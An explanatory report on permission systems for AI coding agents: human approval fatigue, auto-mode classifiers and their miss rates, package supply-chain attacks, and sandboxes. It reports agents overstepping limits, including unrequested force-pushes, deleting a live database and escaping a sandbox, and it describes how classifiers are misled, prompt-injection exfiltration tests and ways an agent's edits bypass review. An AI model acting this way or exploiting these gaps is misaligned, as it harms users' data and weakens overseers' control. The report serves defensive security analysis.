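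People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less review, so approval prompts may give these developers the least protection.

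*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% for the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% for their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was deserved.

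Asking a human reviewer to approve more actions can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second guard gives the reviewer more chances to catch a dangerous action, but it can also wear the reviewer down until they approve every request.

Even an attentive user can only judge what an approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

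### How auto mode decides

Anthropic designed auto mode to replace most prompts without giving the agent a free hand. Each proposed action goes through these steps:

1. **Fixed rules.** Claude Code applies the user's own rules and lets through tools that can only read or search. It ignores rules that would let almost any code run, such as permission for every Python program, because they would bypass the classifier.
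2. **Edits inside the project.** Claude Code allows the agent to edit files in the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review the changes through version control.
3. **A fast filter.** The classifier receives everything else, including command-line actions and calls to outside services. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **A reasoned second look.** If the fast filter flags an action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions never reach this step, which keeps the cost down.

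The standard policy has more than 20 rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or skip reviews that protect other people's work. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the agent is working on, but the user can add other systems, such as the company's own servers.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the run. Since the summer, Anthropic has designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outsider, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

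#### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds from the classifier everything the agent has written to the user, so that the classifier judges the action itself and is not misled by a persuasive explanation. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file was certainly its own.

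Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls from the classifier's input, because they could contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including both the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding results from the classifier can leave it without the context it needs to judge an action. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't distinguish a job the agent found in a list from one it made up. In the chart example, the classifier would have no information about last quarter's chart even if the agent had listed the folder's contents first. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of this missing context. For example, the classifier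 now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work in Git.

A subagent receives its task from the lead agent as a user message, so whatever the lead agent asks for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the lead agent hands it over. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back to the lead agent, in case something the subagent read has misled it.

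### What the classifier missed in March

Anthropic published its first measurements in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, among 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, among 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

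The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about a third of runs with 100 harmless calls will contain at least one wrong refusal if the errors are independent (1 − 0.996^100 ≈ 0.33). This is why auto mode lets the agent try another route after a refusal instead of ending the run.

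In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated loosely related consent as permission for the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

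The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter and to choose what the classifier should read, so the classifier could do worse on new cases.

### Independent tests of the classifier

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a system that also contains similar jobs belonging to other people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to change something 253 times across 128 such requests. Auto mode allowed 115 of the model's 142 unsafe actions (81%).

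In 51 cases, the agent edited a file in the project folder, so the action never reached the classifier. Often the normal command was missing, so the agent instead changed the file that listed the jobs or stored items. Auto mode allows such edits because users can undo them through version control, but that reasoning fails when the file controls a live system. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it, and it blocked nearly a third of the safe actions it examined.

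Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% error rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They designed their requests to fall right at the edge of what the user had authorised, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The test shows that the error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user states the request. The test also predates the changes Anthropic made over the summer.

Another weakness is that a command's effects may not be clear from its text. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and creates new ones, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, which could include the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 102 tasks in which an ordinary request called for a tool that secretly damaged files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. The test used auto mode's rules with GLM-5.3-Flash as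 the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the results apply to auto mode's design and not to Anthropic's own models.

The researchers then replaced the classifier with a system called Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records which files changed and what the command tried to contact, and gives that report to the approving model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. With the same agent and approving model, the share of tasks with harm fell to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

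Showing the approving model a command's effects also reduced false alarms. Each dangerous task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it had to predict what the command would do, but only 1.0% when it received a record of what had happened. A trial run can't undo effects outside the copy, however, so Caper has to cut off the network while the command runs. Caper is also limited to command-line actions.

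### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with a person, which none of these tests does, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

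The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them faster from the start. Fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

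The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, but there are good reasons not to apply it to every user. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if agents work longer without interruption. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't protecting their own code or a customer's database, and someone paid to complete a session may reasonably assume that the test environment is safe.

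The experiment also measures a particular kind of review, in which one dangerous request appears among many routine ones. Most people use approval prompts this way, so it's a fair test of the old default. But the results are little evidence of how often an engineer would miss a mistake when stopping to examine a single change to a production database. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the comparison covers only the dangerous commands that were missed.

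#### A smaller experiment with plainer prompts

People stopped far more actions when the prompts were fewer and easier to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

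| How permission worked | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model in the second group flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people then approved 46% of them. A classifier that can only flag actions therefore protects less than one that can block them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't improve people's decisions either, though a session this short may not tire anyone.

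Standing rules didn't help because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. When prompted, people in this group approved more of the overreaching actions than the others did.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment. Many of the actions in Yan's experiment were unrequested but not dangerous, and a person who approves travel insurance for $12 may want it. The overreach people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which at least 84% of people in every group allowed. Still, Yan's experiment suggests that human reviewers' detection rates don't have to be very low.

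### Did auto mode prevent harm in real sessions?

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

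These are shares of the flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each mode caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers that would rule this out.

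Users also choose their mode, and someone about to change a live system may switch to manual approval because the work is risky. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't solve either problem. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence because the person and the classifier judged the same commands.

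### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own version, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex already confines the agent to a sandbox, so the reviewing model checks only requests to go beyond it, for example to contact a website or change a file in another folder. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

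| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, close to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. But the two companies used different cases, so we can't tell from these figures which product is safer.

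OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about what the reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's reviewer receives relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. It could therefore check whether a job name came from a real list, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But an attacker or an overconfident agent might have written some of what it reads, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

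Codex handles refusals much as Claude Code does. The agent has to find a safer route or ask the user, and Codex interrupts the work after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes the override into account and may still refuse.

How much Auto-review catches depends on how the user has set up the sandbox, because the reviewer receives only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. If the sandbox let the agent write to the sales folder, Auto-review would not stop it from replacing last quarter's `chart.png`. The reviewer would receive an attempt to upload the sales figures if the sandbox blocked network access. Some OpenAI employees had weakened their sandboxes by allowing every command that starts with "python", as many Claude Code users had.

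### Willison's objection

When auto mode appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against planted instructions because it is non-deterministic. A model that blocks a command today may allow the same command tomorrow, or a slightly different version of it. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections the same way every time.

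The experiment with 1,053 testers changed part of Willison's view. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions.

His objection is strongest when an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier blocks 89% of dangerous commands and its errors are independent, an attacker who gets an agent to propose ten different ones has about a 69% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 0.69). The limit on repeated refusals reduces that chance but doesn't remove it. A firm block on network access would stop all ten if they relied on the network.

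Human reviewers are non-deterministic too, so that objection to classifiers doesn't justify going back to permission prompts. Fixed limits also can't cover every decision. A sandbox can keep an agent out of the company's payroll system, but if the agent is allowed to change the sales folder, no fixed rule can determine whether the user wants a particular old chart replaced. A classifier or a person has to judge what the user meant. It makes sense to use a classifier for those decisions and firm limits for anything that must never happen.

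### Which actions should a person still approve?

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand. In March it described auto mode as a replacement for switching the checks off, and warned that it could be worse than having a person carefully review every action.

Some customers Vorwerck interviewed already divide the work this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production systems. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both exceptions involve actions that are hard to undo. These are success stories on the seller's website, so they show that the arrangement is practical but are not evidence that it prevents accidents.

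None of the studies above measured how well experts do when they review only a few important actions in systems they are responsible for. The best available hint comes from the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, in which developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without scrutiny. These developers may simply be more careful, but a list of changes also gives a reviewer something concrete to check.

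A good approval prompt would therefore describe an action's effect as well as the command. In the PocketOS case, even a careful reader who saw only the deletion request could have made the same wrong guess as the agent about what it would affect. The reader would have been much less likely to approve the deletion by mistake if the prompt had also shown that the storage volume held the live customer database and its backups.

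## What should happen when an agent wants to install software?

An install command is hard to describe in an approval prompt because it is a short command with extensive effects. When the agent in the sales-chart example finds that matplotlib, a popular plotting package, is missing, it may ask to run `pip install matplotlib`, which uses Python's standard installer, pip.

### What the command does

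1. **It turns a name into a file.** By default, pip asks the Python Package Index (PyPI) for the newest suitable version of whatever somebody has published under that name. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and nobody reviews a first upload.
2. **It fetches dependencies.** Matplotlib needs about ten other packages, which its developers chose.
3. **It may run code.** Some packages include a setup script, which pip runs with the user's rights. The script can read any file the user can read, including stored passwords.
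4. **It leaves a lasting change.** The packages stay on the machine, and other programs may load them later.

The user approves one package name, but the code installed depends on what many strangers have published by then, so the same command can install different code tomorrow. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a study of npm, the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI, which found that installing an average package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

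### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register a package under such a name and wait for someone to install it, a tactic researchers call slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

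Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models.

Most invented names are still harmless, because the installer reports that it can't find the package. Of 2,282 invented names, somebody registered 25 within about six months, at least one with malware. But Churilov didn't count wrong names that already belonged to existing packages, and an installer will install those. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. An agent therefore can't establish that a package is safe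 by checking that its name exists.

Churilov's models also answered from memory, while an agent can look at the project first. In a small test by Bagmar and Saraf, a project's documentation didn't name the Celery package it used, but all seven models identified it every time. The test was easy, though, because Celery is well known.

Invented package names can also spread through the instructions that agents read. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how the security researcher Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` in January 2026, a name that a model had apparently made up by blending the names of two real packages. By then, 237 public code repositories contained the name, nearly all of them copies of one set of agent skills. Eriksen's empty package then got one to four downloads on most days. He attributes these to agents following the skills, though the download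 counts can't confirm who was behind them.

### What agents check before they install

Bagmar and Saraf planted problems in the setup files of realistic projects and asked agents to install everything the projects needed. They counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided it or raised it before installing. The table shows three of the nine combinations of harness and model.

| Problem in the project's files | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Cursor, choosing its own model |
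|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling (`tranformers`) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Plausible variant (`azurecore` for `azure-core`) | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Download from an untrusted local server | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Extra download server hidden in a list of packages | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

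Agents were much better at spotting a bad name than a bad source. Detection also depended on the harness. In Copilot's command-line tool, the same Opus model caught the untrusted local server in only 9 of 30 runs. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught an untrusted server on the public internet in every run with Copilot and in none with Claude Code.

No combination refused to install a vulnerable version in any of 270 runs. Opus often named the vulnerability after installing the package, which helps if the flaw does no immediate harm but comes too late if the package runs malicious code during installation. An explicit instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's refusals from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10, so the model could already identify vulnerable versions.

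Bagmar and Saraf then wrote a fixed program that checks names, sources and versions before pip runs. It caught 10 of the 11 problems they tested it on. They had built it for those problems, so it would probably do worse against an attacker who knew how it worked.

### A genuine package with malicious code

Checking the name and source doesn't help when an attacker takes over the real package. LiteLLM, which lets programs use many language models through one interface, has 15 to 20 million installs a week. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its release process and that attackers had already compromised.

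The second version, 1.82.8, contained a malicious file that Python runs every time it starts. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the package was enough to trigger it, even if no program used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that developers use to log in to servers, and sent them to the attackers.

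Accounts differ on how long this lasted. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the index and published its account last, so its figures are probably the best. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package in roughly the first five hours to check their machine.

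PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version. FutureSearch checked 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% had version rules that allowed the malicious releases. Requiring an exact version, such as `litellm==1.80.0`, blocked those releases, unlike setting a minimum version, such as `litellm>=1.80`.

One FutureSearch developer got the malware without asking for LiteLLM. As FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains, the code editor Cursor started an MCP server on the developer's computer, and the program that launches such servers automatically downloaded the newest LiteLLM. No model had chosen to install anything, so a classifier that checks an agent's actions would have had no action to check. The developer noticed only because a bug in the malware started thousands of processes and froze the machine.

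### Skills and MCP servers change later tasks

A skill or MCP server can affect every later task because it gives the agent new instructions or tools, whereas a plotting package mostly matters when a program draws a chart. A skill guides how the agent uses the rights it already has, but doesn't add to the user's rights on the machine.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. They judged 5.4% suspicious or malicious, but half of all the skills had instructions or scripts that could lead the agent to run commands, and 13% could reach credentials. For every flagged skill with high or critical exposure, about four others had the same level of exposure and no sign of bad intent. A language model inferred these abilities from the skills' files. In a test session, only about one skill in twelve led the agent to run a command, but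 the session exercised only part of each skill, so the true share lies between one in twelve and half.

A skill's description is a poor guide to what the skill can do. Its author can list the tools it uses, but in at least one major agent the list removes approval prompts for those tools and doesn't block others. Only 13% of skills with a readable description listed any tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do.

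Marketplace scans aren't enough either, because they miss some malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 malicious skills that reviewers confirmed by hand, 262 of them in three registries that already claim to check for malware. Models also recommend skills that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented names. According to *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), an attacker who registered the 500 most common invented names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations in one experiment.

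A skill that is safe today can also become unsafe if a package it relies on changes. Among skills that rely on outside packages, 99% left at least one without a fixed version. LiteLLM's malware got into the MCP server because its version wasn't fixed either. FutureSearch has since moved its server off users' machines, so a bad dependency can no longer read their files, though users still have to trust FutureSearch with whatever they send it.

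### Which policy stops which risk?

| Policy | Invented name | Malicious release of a genuine package | Risky skill or MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Helps if the user checks the name | Rarely helps, because the request looks normal | Helps if the user learns what it can do |
| Allow only packages the project already declares | Stops names the agent makes up | Doesn't help unless versions are fixed | Helps only if the rule covers skills and servers |
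| Fixed versions with checksums | Doesn't help if the name was wrong to begin with | Stops releases newer than the fixed one | Stops later changes, but not what it can already do |
| Private registry | Stops names the company hasn't approved | Helps if someone reviews or delays new releases | Helps only if it covers skills and servers |
| Waiting period for new releases | Helps only if the attacker registered the name recently | Stops releases that others catch in time | Helps with the packages it downloads |
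| Disposable environment | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, and it disappears with the environment |

**Declared packages.** When Claude Code's auto mode came out in March, its default rules let the agent install packages named in the project's own list, as long as the agent hadn't edited the list in that session. The agent in the chart example therefore couldn't add matplotlib to the list and then treat it as approved. But Willison noted on the day of the LiteLLM attack that the rule gave no protection if the list included LiteLLM without a fixed version. The agent could then install the attackers' code because the project's author had approved the package by name.

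A lock file records the exact version of every package and a checksum, a short code calculated from the package file's contents. If the contents change, the installer rejects the file. A version number alone gives less protection, because PyPI used to let publishers add new files to old releases. An attacker with a stolen password could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. Willison (2026) reported that PyPI began to reject new files for releases more than 14 days old in July 2026.

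A lock file protects only the project that uses it. If a developer publishes a package that accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, people who install that package still get the newest LiteLLM.

A company can keep its own collection of approved packages, called a **private registry**. The agent must install only from that registry, because if pip can also search another server, it generally takes the higher version number. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a hostile server offered version 99.0.0 of the testing tool pytest, and pip selected it over the real one.

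**A waiting period.** PyPI recommends that installers ignore very new releases, which gives other people time to find malware. In pip's settings, a three-day wait looks like this:

```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

This wait would have stopped the LiteLLM attack and a similar one on the package telnyx, which lasted three hours and 42 minutes. If everyone waited, fewer victims would report attacks, but researchers also scan new uploads.

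The drawback is that security fixes arrive late too. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) take the opposite approach in *YUL*, with a program that blocks any version except the newest and tells the agent what to use. They found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Most of the Claude cases involved GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code, and neither model chose an outdated Python package from PyPI. Outdated versions aren't always dangerous. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* that agents picked a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases.

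During the LiteLLM attack, a rule requiring the newest version would have rejected the safe release and recommended the malicious one. A better default is to install the newest release that is at least a few days old, with an exception for security fixes. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already make that exception.

The agent can install the package in a **disposable environment**, a temporary copy of the system that it deletes afterwards. This helps only if the copy contains no passwords and no more of the user's files than the job needs. Python's "virtual environments" don't give this protection, because they only keep one project's packages apart from another's, and the code inside them can still read everything the user can.

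For the chart, the agent could avoid most of the risk by using a disposable environment that contains only the sales figures and installing a specific release that is at least a few days old.

### A good permission request

Eriksen gives a real example of a poor request. When npx, a tool that downloads and runs JavaScript packages, can't find a package on the machine, it gives the package's name and asks whether to proceed. For the chart, the equivalent would be:

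```
Need to install: matplotlib
OK to proceed? (y)
```

A better request might look like this (the details are illustrative):

```
Install matplotlib 3.10.0?

Reason:         to draw the sales chart; no plotting software found
Source:         pypi.org, files match the saved checksums
Release age:    more than a year
Also installs:  numpy, pillow and 8 others (show list)
Location:       a temporary environment, deleted after this task
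Access:         a copy of sales.csv; no passwords, no network
                after installation
To remove:      delete the environment
If you refuse:  I can make a simpler chart without it

[Install]  [Refuse]  [Show all files]
```

The harness should use the package index and its own settings to fill in everything except the reason and the alternative, because a model that invents a package name could also invent its source and age. The release age is especially useful. On March 24, it would have shown that the newest LiteLLM release was minutes or hours old.

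The line about removal is accurate only because of the line about access, because deleting the environment can't undo a leak. That is why LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine as well as remove the malicious file.

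## Which limits hold even when the agent is wrong?

Even a well-designed permission request depends on somebody judging it correctly. Limits on what the agent can reach reduce the harm when that judgment fails. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, distinguishes what the agent can touch from when it must ask. Approval prompts and classifiers determine when it must ask, while what it can touch depends on the operating system, the network and the services it uses.

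Some rules restrict an agent's access less than they appear to. In Claude Code, for example, a user can forbid commands that start with certain words. The harness compares the rule with the text of the command but has no control over what a program does once it is running, so a permitted script can still delete files.

### How a computer confines a program

A program can open a file or connect to a server only through the operating system, which can block it. In a sandbox, the operating system starts the agent's command with fewer rights than the user has, and every program the command starts inherits the same limits. These limits apply whether the agent made a mistake, followed planted instructions or had a good reason.

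In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the engineer Wiesen describes how OpenAI's first version changed the settings many programs read before they connect to the internet. Most connections then failed, but any program that ignored the settings could still get through. The current version runs commands as a separate Windows user, and the firewall blocks that user's outgoing connections, but somebody with administrator rights has to set it up.

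Containers and virtual machines separate the agent from the rest of the computer more fully. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes where the company uses each method:

| Method | How it separates the agent | Where Anthropic uses it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system sandbox | Commands run on the user's machine with fewer rights | Claude Code | Some tools stop working |
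| Container | Programs get their own files and processes but usually share the core of the operating system | Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service | The agent can't use the files on the user's machine |
| Virtual machine | Software imitates a whole computer, which can open only the folders the user has chosen | Claude Cowork, an agent for office work | It starts slowly, and the company's security software can't monitor what happens inside |

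None of these methods is perfect. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. In Anthropic's own products, the components that failed were ones the company had built itself, not the widely used standard ones.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If an agent can connect to any server, it can send out every file it can read, including passwords. If it can change any file, it may be able to alter the system so that a later program gets network access the agent lacks. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) therefore treats a sandbox as effective only if it limits both network and file access.

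Anthropic tested this risk on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that judges actions by what the user wants had little chance of catching this, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside server would have stopped it.

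A list of allowed servers can permit more than intended. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed that address. An outside report then showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to a stranger's account on those same servers, even though the sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic now assumes that allowing an address permits the use of everything available there. It also added a proxy that relays the agent's connections and rejects any request to Anthropic without the session's own token.

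### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

According to Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026), Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026. Their defaults differ. The table compares Codex and Claude Code, the two this section has discussed most, based on OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* and *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Except in the first row, the Claude Code column assumes that the user has turned the sandbox on.

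| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | Yes | No |
| Where can commands write? | The project folder and temporary folders, except for protected settings | The same |
| What can they read? | Nearly everything the user can read | Most of the machine, including common credential files |
| Can they use the network? | No | Only sites on a list that starts empty; the permission mode determines what happens with others |
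| Can a command leave the sandbox? | Yes, with approval | Yes, with approval, unless the user has turned this option off |
| What about Windows? | Codex has its own Windows sandbox | Commands run without a sandbox, except in a Linux environment on the Windows machine |

With either sandbox on, a command could still overwrite last quarter's `chart.png`, but it couldn't upload the sales figures until somebody approved the connection.

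Both products let commands read files outside the project. OpenAI explains that programming tools depend on files all over the machine, so restricting reads to the project would break many ordinary tasks. But a command may then also be able to read a forgotten file with a password in it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking reads outside the project.

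Users can tighten the defaults. In Codex, they can do this with a permission profile, a feature that was still in beta in mid-2026. For the sales chart, a profile in the format described in OpenAI's *Permissions* could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "sales-chart"

[permissions.sales-chart]
extends = ":workspace"     # project folder writable, network off

[permissions.sales-chart.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
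"old-charts" = "read"      # commands can open these but not change them
"**/*.env" = "deny"        # files that often contain passwords
```

This would have protected last quarter's chart if the user had first moved it to the `old-charts` folder.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. To confine all of these, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes that send every command from Claude Code or Codex to a separate Linux sandbox, where it can reach only the folders and servers that the user allows.

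### Why a local sandbox can't protect a remote service

Once a request leaves the machine, the sandbox has no effect on it. A cloud provider that receives a request to delete a database checks whether the credential is valid and has permission to delete it. The provider can't tell whether an administrator sent the request on purpose or an agent sent it by mistake.

Hiding a credential from an agent keeps the agent from leaking it, but the agent can still use it. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of the real credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real one into requests to approved servers. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes a similar method. If the agent sends an approved server a request to delete a database, the proxy will insert the real credential into that request too.

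The proxy gives more protection if it also checks what the request would do. In the online version of Claude Code, the agent has a limited credential that works only with a Git proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is pushing to the correct branch before adding the real credential. A proxy for a cloud provider could refuse deletions in the same way, if the agent had no other credential for that provider.

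### What would have saved the database?

The table applies each protection to a case like the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent found a token and used it to delete a live database and its backups.

| Protection | Would it have saved the data? |
|---|---|
| A sandbox that blocks the provider's address | Yes, unless somebody approved the connection |
| A token that can't delete storage | Yes |
| A token that expires after an hour | Yes, if it had expired before the agent found it |
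| A separate identity for the agent | Only if that identity couldn't delete live data and the agent had no access to other credentials |
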